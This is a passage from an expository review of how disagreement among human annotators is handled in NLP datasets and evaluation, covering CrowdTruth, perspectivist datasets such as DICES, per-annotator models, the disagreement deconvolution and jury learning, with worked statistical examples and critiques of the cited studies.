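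The advantage was clearer for sounds, which people described in their own words. In one example, five of ten people described a sound as "animal", three as "dog barking", two as "walking", and one each as "echo" and "loud". Majority voting keeps only "animal", while CrowdTruth keeps all five descriptions at 0.1, the best cut-off for this task. One person tagged another sound "balloon popping" and another tagged it "gunshot", and the researchers accepted both. Only one of those can have made the noise, and whoever recorded it presumably knows which, but both may be good descriptions of how it sounds.

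### An F1 score that discounts contested items

The medical paper also introduced a version of F1 that uses the crowd's scores in testing. Ordinary F1 combines precision (the share of flagged sentences that are correct) with recall (the share of correct sentences that the software finds). In the weighted version, a sentence whose gold label is positive counts for s, the crowd's score for the relation. A sentence whose gold label is negative counts for 1 − s if the software wrongly flags it:

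P′ = Σ s·TP / (Σ s·TP + Σ (1 − s)·FP)

R′ = Σ s·TP / (Σ s·TP + Σ s·FN)

F1′ = 2P′R′ / (P′ + R′)

For each sentence, TP is 1 if the software correctly flags it, FP is 1 if the software wrongly flags it, and FN is 1 if the software should have flagged it but didn't. Each is 0 otherwise.

Uma and colleagues illustrate this with four sentences that all express the relation according to the gold label, and have crowd scores of 0.2, 0.2, 1 and 0.8. Software that finds only the last two has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, so its F1 is 0.67. Its weighted recall is 1.8/2.2 = 0.82, and its weighted F1 is 0.90. Software that finds only the first two has the same ordinary F1 of 0.67, but a weighted recall of 0.4/2.2 = 0.18 and a weighted F1 of 0.31. (The figures printed in their table are different and don't follow from the formulas.)

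The weights change how much a mistake lowers the score, but not what counts as a mistake. Software that matches every gold label, including on the two sentences where most of the crowd disagreed with the gold label, still gets a perfect score. Someone who thinks those sentences have no correct answer wouldn't want to score either answer as wrong, but the weights only reduce the penalty.

The score gives the biggest discounts to sentences where the crowd rejects the gold label, not simply to those where people disagree. If five annotators choose "causes" and five choose another relation, the crowd's score for "causes" is 0.71, so missing it counts 71% as much as missing a unanimous one. If everyone rejects the gold label, a mistake doesn't count at all. The expert may have made an error in such a case, or the crowd may have, as with the bone fragments, and the sentence need not be ambiguous.

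In the medical experiment, weighting raised the crowd-trained software's F1 on "causes" from 0.642 to 0.687 and the student-trained software's from 0.638 to 0.658. Dumitrache and colleagues take these increases as evidence that ambiguous sentences were hurting the software's performance. However, the crowd-trained software's lead also grew from 0.004 to 0.029, and the scores used to weight the test came from the same crowd that had labeled that software's training data.

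## Perspectivist datasets of offensive and unsafe language

CrowdTruth gives little weight to annotators who keep disagreeing with the rest of the crowd. Perspectivists want to keep these annotators' labels, especially for judgements of offensive comments and unsafe chatbot replies, where a persistent dissenter may represent a group that the majority overlooks. Basile, Cabitza and colleagues (2021) gave the movement its main definitions in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, and Cabitza, Campagner and Basile published a revised version under the same title in 2023. Both versions object to reducing many labels to one but leave open whether a correct label exists.

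### Weak and strong perspectivism

Strong perspectivists keep the differing labels in training or testing, while weak perspectivists may merge them beforehand. Even a meeting where experts discuss a case and agree on a diagnosis counts as weak perspectivism, as long as everyone can speak.

These definitions concern when researchers merge the labels, so people with quite different views about hidden facts can satisfy either one. Basile and colleagues list weighted voting, which counts annotators with higher estimated reliability more heavily, as a weak method. Dawid and Skene's model would therefore qualify as weak. Basile and colleagues include training on soft labels among the strong methods and give CIFAR-10H as an example, although every photograph in that dataset has one right answer.

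Another weak method collects at least 12 labels per item and keeps the majority label if the majority is statistically significant. Otherwise, it discards the item. With 12 labels, the usual 5% threshold requires a split of at least ten to two. If 60% of a population finds a comment hateful, 12 randomly chosen members would split that clearly only about 9% of the time, so the comment would usually be discarded. A method can therefore count as perspectivist and still remove most of the items people disagree about.

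The boundary between weak and strong perspectivism is also unclear. Basile and colleagues describe copying an item once for each label it received as the easiest way to be strongly perspectivist, but their table of methods lists copying as weak. The same table lists training on soft labels as strong, although it minimises the same loss as training on the copies.

Sirotkina (2026), in *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder*, distinguishes weak from strong perspectivism by beliefs about truth. On this reading, weak perspectivists assume that a correct answer exists and that some annotators come closer to it, while strong perspectivists assume that several valid answers coexist and that correctness is relative to a group. This distinction is clearer, but it changes the definitions. The CIFAR-10H networks would be strongly perspectivist in how they were trained, but weakly perspectivist in the assumption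 that each photograph has a correct label.

### Labelling as measurement, including in medicine

Basile and colleagues treat labelling as a kind of measurement, in which someone assigns a symbol to a thing. They borrow a standard from metrology, the science of measurement, that a dependable measurement must be about the object and must not depend on who makes it. The measured property need not be physical, and could be something like skill at chess. They propose an "intersubjectivity spectrum" instead of a sharp line between objective and subjective tasks, with agreement between annotators as a guide to where a task falls.

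Agreement is a poor guide to whether there is a fact, as their own medical examples show. They report agreement as kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Kappa was only 0.25 when pathologists graded slides of ovarian cancer, and 0.29 for detecting ischemia, an inadequate blood supply, from recordings of brain activity. Yet a patient's blood supply doesn't depend on how doctors read the recording. Conversely, everyone might agree on a matter of taste.

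Cabitza and colleagues also describe a study in which 13 radiologists diagnosed 427 images and none of them agreed with the majority on more than 89% of cases. They conclude that the majority's labels represented few of the radiologists, if any. But patients need a correct diagnosis more than a representative one, and an excellent gold label can produce this same pattern. If the diagnosis is yes or no and each radiologist is independently right 85% of the time, the majority is right 99.9% of the time, and each radiologist agrees with it on about 85% of the images. Shared mistakes would make the majority less accurate.

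There are still good reasons to keep the labels in medicine. Both versions suggest that the labels can alert doctors to borderline cases and discourage them from relying too heavily on software. These benefits are possible even if there is a hidden fact about every patient.

All three positions on hidden facts appear in the two texts:

- **A hidden fact.** Some cases are so complex that most raters get them wrong and the real experts are a minority. The advice to recruit enough raters for a majority of "superhuman accuracy" also assumes that there is something to be accurate about.
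- **Indeterminacy.** Some phenomena resist division into categories, and evaluation is harder without a "uniquely defined ground truth".
- **Relative truth.** Majority voting presents the majority group's "truth" as if it were objective.

Both texts also say that one thing can legitimately belong to several categories at once. This can be true without relativism, since a photograph can show both a street and the inside of a city regardless of who looks at it.

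On the most charitable reading, different positions suit different items, but the texts move between positions without a rule for telling which applies. Cabitza and colleagues call disagreement "essentially irreducible" both when most raters are wrong and when an item is ambiguous. One of their examples is Parkinson's disease. Raters in one study disagreed in over half of cases, and group discussion did not remove all the disagreement. That may show that the diagnosis is difficult, but not that patients have no definite condition. Cabitza and colleagues do list separating subjectivity from error as an open problem, and ask when it is possible at all.

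### When guidelines create the right answer

A project's designers can sometimes settle what counts as correct. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish two kinds of project. In a prescriptive project, the designers write one view into detailed guidelines and ask annotators to apply it. In a descriptive project, they ask annotators for their own judgements. A social-media company needs prescriptive data to enforce its policy, while a researcher studying what people find hateful needs descriptive data. Röttger and colleagues complain that most projects choose neither approach, so their data reflects neither a consistent policy nor an interpretable survey of opinion.

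They randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20, and all three groups labelled the same 200 tweets.

| Question and instructions | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?", with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| The same question about criteria, with only a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

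(A kappa of 0.20 goes with 73.9% agreement because most labels were the same, so chance alone would produce about 67%.)

The detailed guidelines raised agreement by stipulating an answer to the question, without anyone discovering anything new about the tweets. An annotator who departs from the guidelines makes an error even if their personal view of the tweet is reasonable. Another company could write different guidelines and presumably get equally high agreement on different labels. High agreement in a prescriptive project is therefore not evidence of a fact that existed before the guidelines.

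The third group's results show that an impersonal question is not enough. Without detailed guidance, these annotators seem to have relied on their own views, and the tweets they disagreed about did not differ systematically from those the first group disagreed about.

In a descriptive project, the correct answer to "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" depends on the annotator's own feelings. Annotators can still misread a post or click the wrong button, but comparing their answers with other people's won't reveal these mistakes. Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that disagreement in such a project may come from either beliefs or mistakes. They also say that hate speech has "no single objective truth", but disagreement alone can't establish that.

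In their survey *Perspectivist approaches to natural language processing*, Frenda, Abercrombie and colleagues (2024) classify perspectivist annotation as descriptive rather than prescriptive. In practice, many projects mix the two. Fleisig and colleagues give the example of a painting of a bird, which annotators may label "painting" or "bird" but not "cat". They say researchers often leave such limits unstated for concepts like toxicity, where they are hardest to set.

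### DICES

Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, collected far more safety ratings per chatbot conversation than the three to five that most projects collect. In conversations of up to five turns, people tried to provoke the chatbot into an undesirable reply, and raters judged its last reply. DICES-990 has 990 conversations with 60 to 70 ratings each, from a pool of 173 people in the United States and India. For DICES-350, 123 people in the United States each rated all 350 conversations. Removing 19 of them as spammers, for example because they finished suspiciously fast or gave every conversation the same label, left 104 ratings per conversation.

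An overall verdict of "unsafe" can rest on very different kinds of judgement. Raters answered separate questions about harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political content and violations of the company's policy. The misinformation question covers theories that are "demonstrably false or outdated", so someone who believes a conspiracy theory can answer it wrongly, whatever their background. The company's policy partly determines the answer to the policy question. Informed people could more plausibly disagree about whether a joke is unfairly biased. A 60/40 split on safety may combine all of these judgements, but the dataset keeps the separate answers, so an analyst can check which ones contributed.

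For DICES-350, the researchers aimed to recruit equal numbers of people in 12 groups, formed by crossing three age groups with four racial or ethnic groups. The final pool had 21 Asian, 23 Black, 22 Latine, 13 multiracial and 25 white raters. This balance makes groups easier to compare, but a soft label made from the pooled ratings depends on whom the researchers recruited and doesn't directly estimate the views of the country. Suppose 30% of white raters and 50% of the others find a reply unsafe. The share in this pool is 45%, but it would be 38% in a population that is 60% white.

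Even 104 raters give imprecise results for small groups. If a group of 23 splits about evenly on a conversation, the share giving either answer has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. For one of the 12 smaller groups, with about eight people, it is about 18 points. Averaging over conversations reduces this error only partly, because the same few people rated all of them.

The paper's example of a group difference is agreement among raters of the same race. Latine raters agreed with one another significantly more than other groups did on a standard measure of reliability, but white raters agreed most when the measure was the share who chose the most popular answer. Such measures can easily conflict. If everyone in a group independently answers "safe" 90% of the time, the most popular answer gets about 90% of the votes, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is zero. Neither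 measure shows which group judges safety correctly. Aroyo and colleagues treat demographic categories as stand-ins for social experience, and say it is debatable whether the differences reflect bias, disagreement or diversity.

DICES is intended as a shared benchmark for comparing groups of raters and testing ways of combining ratings. Researchers can also draw a few ratings at random to see what a typical small project would have found. For example, if 40% of raters call a reply unsafe, a majority of three randomly chosen raters will call it unsafe about 35% of the time.

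The same dataset can support different definitions of a correct prediction. DICES-350 has a safety expert's gold label for every conversation as well as the crowd's ratings, so a model could be right by the expert's standard but wrong by the crowd's. *SimBench* (2025) uses DICES-990 to test how well language models simulate the answers of raters grouped by country, age, gender and education. For that purpose, a model should reproduce a group's mistakes as well as its values.

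### One output for each annotator

Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2022), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, proposed a classifier that predicts every annotator's label separately. A shared network converts the text into numbers, and each annotator has their own output layer, called a head, which converts those numbers into a prediction of that person's label. The training loss for a comment x is

L(x) = −Σ ln q_a(y_a | x)

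where y_a is annotator a's label, q_a is the probability that their head gives it, and the sum runs over the people who labelled the comment. Everyone's labels train the shared network, but each head learns only from its own annotator.

Rodrigues and Pereira's crowd layer also has a separate part for each annotator, but those parts start from a shared estimate of the truth. In this network, nothing in the formula represents a true label. The target is one person's answer, which suits a relativist. But someone who believes in a hidden fact can use the same network and treat a vote among the heads as a way to cancel out individual errors.

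The main test uses such a vote to combine the heads' predictions into one label, then compares it with the annotators' majority label. Röttger and colleagues report that the design beat standard classifiers at predicting a single label. Frenda and colleagues cite the same work as an example of testing on individual labels, which the heads also make possible. The two tests can give very different results. Suppose annotators A, B and C call a comment hateful and D and E don't, while the heads predict "hateful" for C, D and E only. The pooled label is correct, although four of the five individual predictions are wrong.

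Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026), in *What Majority Labels Hide*, tested the design on 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. Three native speakers of each dialect labelled every comment in that dialect as sexist or not. The researchers trained two Arabic language models in three ways: on majority labels, on soft labels, and with one head per annotator. The table gives the average results on the combined test set. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for the two classes, measured against the majority labels.

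| Training | Macro-F1 | Average error in the share of "sexist" votes |
|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 0.765 | 25 points |
| Soft labels | 0.774 | 23 points |
| One head per annotator | 0.774 | 22 points |

The differences in Macro-F1 were small enough that they could be due to chance. The heads also did not reliably identify which comments people disagreed about. They predicted disagreement on 21% to 33% of comments, close to the true rate, but they chose the wrong comments so often that marking every comment as contested got a better F1 score for detecting disagreement.

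### What the majority labels hid

The Arabic annotators split two to one on 34% of the comments. On these, the majority-trained networks and GPT-5.6 Terra, a general-purpose language model, disagreed with the majority 30% to 45% of the time, compared with 9% to 23% on unanimous comments. On each split comment, one of the three annotators also disagreed with the majority. Bazaid and Zubiaga conclude that the majority label on split comments records which side got two votes, not a fact that a model should be expected to recover. Another possible explanation is that these comments are hard for both people and models to judge correctly.

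Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main cause of the disagreement. The annotators scored at least 95% on hidden check items and repeated their earlier label on 93.4% of the 96 comments they saw again. The share of comments labelled sexist also ranged from 33% to 55% across the three Moroccan annotators, which suggests that they had different thresholds for sexism. But inconsistency may still contribute, because if all the changed labels were on comments the annotators disagreed about, they would have reversed themselves on about one in five of those.

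It is also unclear whether these differences count as perspectives. The guidelines defined sexism, described eight types and listed five kinds of comment about women that are not sexist. In a purely prescriptive project, a departure from such guidelines would be an error or would reveal a gap in them. Bazaid and Zubiaga mostly treat the differences as genuine disagreement.

Their error analysis shows that GPT-5.6 Terra and the trained networks got similar F1 scores by making opposite mistakes. GPT-5.6 Terra flagged too many comments as sexist. Of its 89 false alarms that the networks avoided, 35 were religious or modesty advice, such as telling a woman that the hijab is an obligation. The networks missed 73 sexist comments that GPT-5.6 Terra caught, often generalisations about women buried in longer comments. All three annotators had labelled 23 of the 35 pieces of advice not sexist and 35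 of the 73 missed comments sexist, so in those cases the single F1 score hid the difference between the models, but majority voting hid no disagreement. In another 19 errors, a model flagged a derogatory generalisation about women that the majority had labelled not sexist. Majority voting hid disagreement in 14 of these, where one annotator had agreed with the model.

Sirotkina looks at who is on each side of a disagreement, using about 82,000 ratings that 5,575 American adults gave to 1,264 political images on a seven-point attitude scale. The software predicts from an image whether two groups will rate it similarly or differently. For whichever of the two outcomes was harder to predict, its typical accuracy was 69% for Democrats and Republicans, 79% for liberals and conservatives, and only 50% to 58% for demographic groups, such as men and women.

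A soft label would lose this information, because it would look the same whether annotators split by party or by age. This is a strong reason to record who gave each label, and it doesn't depend on any claim about truth. People who report different attitudes to an image don't contradict each other, just as they wouldn't if "toxic" meant "toxic to me".

Sirotkina then applies the software to 2,343 protest images that other people had rated for violence. Images rated more violent tended to be those that the software predicted Republicans would view more favourably (a correlation of 0.42). Sirotkina takes this to suggest that perceived violence is not politically neutral, but acknowledges that nobody had recorded the raters' politics. Democrats and Republicans might agree completely on how violent an image is and still feel differently about it.

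### Does every annotator's view count?

Valette (2024), in *What Does Perspectivism Mean?*, accuses perspectivists of mistaking sincerity for truth. A sincere label shows what the annotator thinks, which can differ from what the text means. Valette compares perspectivism to the postmodern idea that there are many equal truths, while granting that perspectivists don't claim to offer alternative scientific truths. If every sincere label is valid, that seems to include the label of someone who finds a racist insult harmless because they share the prejudice.

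A relativist can reject that conclusion. Pérez Navarro (2022), in *Equal Validity or Nonneutrality?*, argues that relativism is not committed to the equal validity of radically different views. Declaring all views equally good would require a neutral standpoint, which conflicts with another idea associated with relativism, that no such standpoint exists. From an anti-racist's perspective, the prejudiced annotator is wrong.

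This defends relativism, but it doesn't justify a dataset that counts everyone equally. If two of ten annotators call the insult harmless out of prejudice, the soft label for "hateful" is 0.8, and soft evaluation penalises a model that answers 1. The label accurately records the annotators' answers, and recording a prejudice does not endorse it. The problem begins when a company uses 0.8 as the standard for its filter, because it must then decide whose labels should count. Jury learning makes that choice explicit, and Fleisig and colleagues want researchers to state such decisions openly. They also warn that giving each user a personalised model doesn't remove the problem, since the model might support misinformation that the user already believes.

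A related worry is that perspectivists treat each demographic group as if it had one view. Fleisig and colleagues cite a hate-speech study in which gender, age, education and sexual orientation, each taken alone, did not predict disagreement well. In another study, race was predictive but gender and education weren't, while people's social-media use and opinions about toxic content helped a great deal. Sirotkina's data are consistent with these findings. When each group's raters were randomly split into two halves, the gender gaps in the two halves correlated at only 0.20 across images, compared with 0.74 for the party gaps. A more elaborate model trained on individual ratings did detect some signal, with an accuracy of 62% for gender and 69% for age.

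Fleisig and colleagues respond that people from different backgrounds should be heard even if they often agree. That is a good reason to recruit them, but it doesn't show that each group has its own correct answer. If 14 of the 23 Black raters in DICES-350 called a reply unsafe, a majority vote within the group would count the other nine as mistaken about their own group's standards. The objection to majority voting would then apply within the group too. Keeping all 23 answers avoids this, but then what counts as correct depends on the individual, and the group's answer only summarises its members' answers.

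### The people a label affects

Annotators may also differ from the people a system affects. Fleisig and colleagues report that American workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, are disproportionately white and young, and that a few prolific annotators can dominate a dataset. Keeping every label doesn't correct these imbalances. In the Arabic study, two men and one woman, all aged 20 to 31, annotated each dialect, so the men could outvote the woman on every comment about sexism against women. Separate labels make her dissent visible, but one woman can't represent the women of her country. Bazaid and Zubiaga acknowledge that three annotators can't cover a community's range of views.

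Better representation is expensive. Röttger and colleagues estimate that it takes dozens or even hundreds of annotators per item, and they cite a study that recruited 641 people but could ask them about only 15 texts. A cheaper option is to recruit the people most affected. For example, one project asked women journalists to label harassment aimed at them.

There are two arguments for giving more weight to labels from people in the targeted community. Fleisig and colleagues describe lived experience as a form of expertise. Members of the community may know what a phrase means within it, in which case the average label may be the biased one. This is persuasive, but it assumes that there is something to know and that the majority got it wrong, which is much closer to assuming a hidden fact than to accepting several equally valid views. They also point out that a model's decisions affect some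 people more than others, which is a reason to give the affected group more say even if there is no fact to discover.

Fleisig and colleagues acknowledge that recruiting more people from a small minority can unfairly burden its members. Valette adds that under perspectivism, annotation is still repetitive, solitary, badly paid and sometimes full of hateful material. These conditions can produce variation in the labels. If a tired annotator clicks the wrong button, a dataset that keeps every label will record the mistake as an opinion.

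## The disagreement deconvolution: one true answer per person

One way to tell an annotator's opinion from a slip is to show them the same comment again. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) builds an evaluation method on this idea. It replaces the single correct label for each comment with a primary label for each annotator and comment. The primary label is the one the annotator would give most often if they judged the comment attentively many times, with no memory of their earlier answers. Any other answer counts as noise. The primary label is similar to the truth μ_ij, which Chew and colleagues allow to vary by annotator.

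Gordon and colleagues wanted a new score because a platform must either remove a comment or leave it up. Even if a model predicts a 60/40 split perfectly, at least 40% of people will disagree with whatever the platform does. The new score therefore measures how many people would agree with the one decision. (The same group later built jury learning, which predicts each annotator's answer.)

### How often people flip

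Let p be the flip rate, the probability that an answer differs from the person's primary label. With two possible labels, a person's two answers to the same comment match if neither is a flip or if both are. They therefore contradict themselves at the rate

r = 1 − (1 − p)² − p² = 2p − 2p²

and solving for p gives

p = (1 − √(1 − 2r))/2

The algebra is the same as for inferring accuracy from agreement between two annotators, but here we can choose between the equation's two solutions without assuming that people do better than chance. The primary label is by definition the person's more frequent answer, so p can't exceed one half.

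Ideally, every annotator would judge every comment several times. The main dataset, from Google's Jigsaw unit, has 1.8 million online comments, each labeled by 4 to 10 annotators. It includes 100,696 repeat labels, but very few comments have more than two repeats. Gordon and colleagues therefore sorted the comments into 20 bands by how their labels split and estimated one flip rate per band.

For datasets without repeat labels, Gordon and colleagues used singular value decomposition (SVD), an algorithm from recommender systems that predicts a person's labels from those of people who answer similarly. They counted its errors as flips, so a settled view that nobody else shares looks like a slip. They acknowledge that the algorithm handles such outliers poorly. On web pages rated for adult content, SVD gave a flip rate of 0.226, while actual repeat labels gave 0.054.

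### Sharpening a 60/40 split

Let s be the share of labels that are "toxic" and s* the share of people whose primary label is "toxic". The "toxic" labels come from those people when they don't flip and from everyone else when they do:

s = s*(1 − p) + (1 − s*)p, so s* = (s − p)/(1 − 2p)

With K possible labels, the formula for each label becomes

s* = (s − p/(K − 1)) / (1 − Kp/(K − 1))

provided that a flip is equally likely to land on any of the other labels. Estimation errors can make a share negative, in which case the researchers replace it with zero and rescale the rest.

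In the paper's example, six of ten annotators call a comment toxic. People contradicted themselves on 29.1% of repeats in that band, so p is 0.176, and s* = (0.6 − 0.176)/(1 − 0.352) = 0.65. The 60/40 split becomes about 65/35. The paper reports 54% toxic, 28% not toxic and 18% non-primary labels. The first two figures are the corrected split multiplied by 1 − p, the share of labels that aren't flips. For each comment, the researchers then draw ten labels at random from the corrected distribution and score the classifier's single prediction against all ten.

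The flip rate, p, determines how much disagreement the method keeps. At p = 0 the method treats every label as an opinion, and the split stays at 60/40. At 0.3 the split becomes 75/25, and at 0.4 only the majority label is left. A flip rate of 0.4 means that people contradict themselves 48% of the time, as they would if everyone wavered and said "toxic" 60% of the time. Everyone's primary label would then be "toxic", so the formula's answer is right by its own definition, but a unanimous result is an odd description of people who are close to undecided.

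### Scores for always siding with the majority

Gordon and colleagues applied the method to an "oracle", a classifier that always predicts the annotators' majority label. The oracle would get a perfect score on every dataset if it were tested against majority labels. For Jigsaw they used ROC AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen toxic example above a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half. Random guessing gives an ROC AUC of 0.5.

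| Dataset | Measure | Every label counted as an opinion | After the deconvolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw toxicity | ROC AUC | 0.697 | 0.734 |
| Credibility of articles | Accuracy | 49.1% | 62.6% |
| Adult content of web pages | Accuracy | 79.1% | 79.5% |
| CIFAR-10H | Accuracy | 90.1% | 91.1% |
| Word senses | Accuracy | 98.7% | 99.7% |

The score of a real neural network trained on the Jigsaw data fell from 0.973 against majority labels to 0.726. For adult content, removing the flips hardly changed the score, so nearly all of that disagreement is between people with settled views. The large correction for credibility is less certain, because that dataset has no repeats and the flip rate of 0.302 comes from the SVD method. The CIFAR-10H scores look too low. Uma and colleagues report that the dataset's workers matched the gold label 95% of the time, and the majority label must match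 at least as many of their answers as the gold label does.

The gap between toxicity and image recognition also depends on the measure. After the deconvolution, the oracle's precision on Jigsaw was 0.774 and its recall 0.494, so about half of all "toxic" primary labels belong to comments that the majority finds harmless. If the ROC AUC of 0.734 comes from yes-or-no predictions, it is the average of the recall and the share of "not toxic" labels that the oracle matches, so that share must be 97.4%. About 15% of the labels would then be "toxic", and the oracle would match about 90% of all labels, close to its 91.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10H. Accuracy can make a classifier look better than it is here, since never flagging anything would already match 85% of the labels. But the gap between a ROC AUC of 0.734 and an accuracy of 91.1% doesn't measure a difference in how often people disagree.

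A classifier can exceed the oracle's ROC AUC but not its accuracy, though Gordon and colleagues present the oracle's scores as the highest that any classifier could reach. Suppose 40% of people find each of 100 comments toxic and nobody finds another 100 toxic. The oracle labels all 200 harmless, so its ROC AUC is 0.5. A classifier that ranks the first 100 as more toxic than the second 100 has a ROC AUC of 0.81.

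### Checking against people who answered three times

In 2,662 cases, covering 577 Jigsaw comments, an annotator had labelled the same comment at least three times. Gordon and colleagues took the most frequent answer in each case as the primary label and built an ideal test set from these labels. They then kept one random answer per case and checked whether the deconvolution brought the oracle's scores closer to the ideal ones. The deconvolution closed 27% of the gap in accuracy and 36% of the gap in ROC AUC, and cut the KL divergence between the label distributions from 0.66 to 0.38. The estimated flip rate, 0.112, was close to the observed 0.101.

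The correction therefore goes in the right direction but leaves most of the gap in both scores. It also can't show that people have primary labels, because three answers to a yes-or-no question always have a majority. Someone who answered by tossing a coin would get a primary label too. Their answers would split two to one three times out of four, giving an apparent flip rate of only 25%.

### People with no usual answer

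Gordon and colleagues concede that a fact-checker who labels an article differently on seeing it again has probably not made a mistake. The fact-checker may have noticed different parts of the article, and might accept either label. The method still counts only the more frequent label, the primary label, as correct. If someone would call a comment "toxic" on 51% of occasions, "toxic" becomes the truth for that person and "not toxic" an error. The method no longer assumes that every comment has one true label, but it does assume that each person has one true label for each comment, so it imposes a primary label on people who are undecided.

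Survey researchers have long doubted that every answer reflects an opinion. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) cite Converse's 1964 finding that many people asked the same political question months apart gave essentially random answers. They examined 44 cases in which someone rated an identical chatbot reply more than once and gave scores at least 15 points apart out of 100. They classified 25 as "non-attitudes", where the person had no preference to report, and 14 as preferences formed on the spot. One person gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers made these classifications themselves, based largely on whether the content seemed worth having a view about.

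The corrected split depends heavily on whether everyone wavers a little or some people have no view. Each row of this table exactly fits the paper's example, in which 60% of labels are "toxic" and people contradict themselves on 29.1% of repeats.

| Who flips | Usually "toxic" | Usually "not toxic" | No usual answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, equally often | 65% | 35% | 0% |
| Only people who usually say "toxic" | 79% | 21% | 0% |
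| Only people who usually say "not toxic" | 37% | 63% | 0% |
| Only people who toss a coin | 31% | 11% | 58% |

Two answers per person aren't enough to distinguish these populations, because all four produce the same proportions of matching and conflicting pairs. The deconvolution gives the first row because it assumes that flips are symmetric. If the third row were the true one, most people would usually find the comment harmless, and the method would give the wrong majority.

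There is some evidence against symmetry. In a dataset of harm ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues found that annotators who were less consistent across similar prompts rated content as 13 points less harmful on a 100-point scale. Removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. But this doesn't prove that individuals flip towards "harmless", because someone who rates nearly every prompt close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

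*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) replaces the primary label with a "stable response set", which contains every answer a person would consistently endorse on careful reflection and can include both "yes" and "no". Its model separates errors from the arbitrary choice people make when a form allows only one answer. If the 58% in the last row would accept either label, then "toxic" is acceptable to 89% of people and "not toxic" to 69%. The deconvolution would instead estimate that 65% agree with "toxic" and 35% with "not toxic". A response set is still a fact about each person, but people don't have to choose between answers when they see no choice to make. To use response sets, projects would have to ask a different question, since most existing datasets record only one forced choice.

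Even without response sets, corrected scores depend heavily on the statistical method. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) used a related correction to estimate the lowest possible error rate for predicting a random annotator's label among seven emotion categories. With about 3.4 annotators per text, the estimates ranged from 26% to 39% depending on the estimator, and removing the estimated noise lowered the 26% figure to 20%.

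### How often annotators contradict themselves

Few projects collect the repeated labels that the deconvolution needs. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) found that only 56 of more than 80,000 papers on language processing reported annotators' agreement with themselves. They then had 16 people label 50 items for each of four tasks and label them again two weeks later. Earlier annotators had disagreed about these items. People repeated their own answer 74.2% of the time, while two different people agreed 66.7% of the time.

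Under the deconvolution's assumptions, these results would mean that much of the disagreement comes from people's own inconsistency. For offensive language, annotators matched themselves 74.4% of the time and each other 68.3%. If everyone departs from their primary label equally often on every comment, two people's primary labels would match 87.5% of the time, and inconsistency would account for more than half of the visible disagreement. The same figures would mean something quite different if some annotators had labeled at random.

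Abercrombie and colleagues had hoped to use the two kinds of agreement to separate subjective items, where each person is consistent but people differ, from ambiguous ones, where people also contradict themselves. Two researchers classified the items by reading them, but they often disagreed about which were which, and their final categories didn't predict either kind of agreement.

Flip rates also depend on how long researchers wait before asking again. Abercrombie and colleagues cite two studies that varied the wait, and in both, consistency fell as the wait grew. People can remember their answers after a short wait, which makes p too low, and can change their minds during a long one, which the formula counts as noise.

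The strength of a preference may also affect how consistently a person repeats it. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same pairs of chatbot replies again after three days. They favoured the same reply 73.9% of the time if they had first called it much better, and 58.6% if they had called it slightly better. With only 75 repeated comparisons, that difference could be chance. The researchers tested their model on only the strong preferences, which avoids estimating a flip rate but leaves out the comparisons people found close.

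Repeated answers can also change in patterned ways. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), one expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labeled each segment with one of seven narrative functions, then repeated the task twice, at intervals of five weeks to ten months. The labels matched poorly between readings, with a kappa of 0.17 to 0.29. But in two of the myths, the expert often assigned much the same sequence of functions, shifted one step earlier or later. These shifts violate the formula for several labels, which requires slips to be independent and equally likely to land on any other label. Shvets studied only one reader and noticed the pattern before designing the test for it.

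Annotators may agree more when they answer a second time. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators scored texts for subjectivity and later scored some of them again. Their second scores correlated more strongly with each other (0.678) than with their own first scores. Scores changed most on the texts they had first disagreed about most, a pattern that chance alone would tend to produce. But if the annotators had come to understand the task better, their first answers would be a poor guide to what they thought later, and averaging over both rounds would give a primary label that they no longer held.

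## Jury learning: choosing whose answers decide

The disagreement deconvolution estimates how many people would agree with a decision, but it does not determine whose agreement matters. If 40% of people find a comment toxic, a platform may want to know whether those are the people it attacks. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets the developer choose whose answers count by filling a jury with annotators from particular groups. Software then predicts how those annotators would rate the comment and combines the predictions into a verdict. Ordinary majority voting also has a jury in this sense, but nobody chose its makeup, and in the toxicity dataset that the researchers used, it is 74% white.

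### From a comment to a verdict

The dataset contains 107,620 social media comments. Five annotators from a pool of 17,280 rated each comment on a scale from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). The annotators also reported their gender, race, politics and other characteristics. If every rating of 1 or more counts as "toxic", two annotators disagree about a comment 35.9% of the time.

A neural network predicts a rating by combining several embeddings, which are lists of numbers that training adjusts. A text embedding from BERTweet, a language model trained on tweets, represents the comment. Group embeddings represent the annotator's gender, race, politics and so on, and everyone in a group shares them. An individual embedding represents how the annotator differs from other members of the same groups. Training reduces the squared difference between the network's prediction and the annotator's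 rating.

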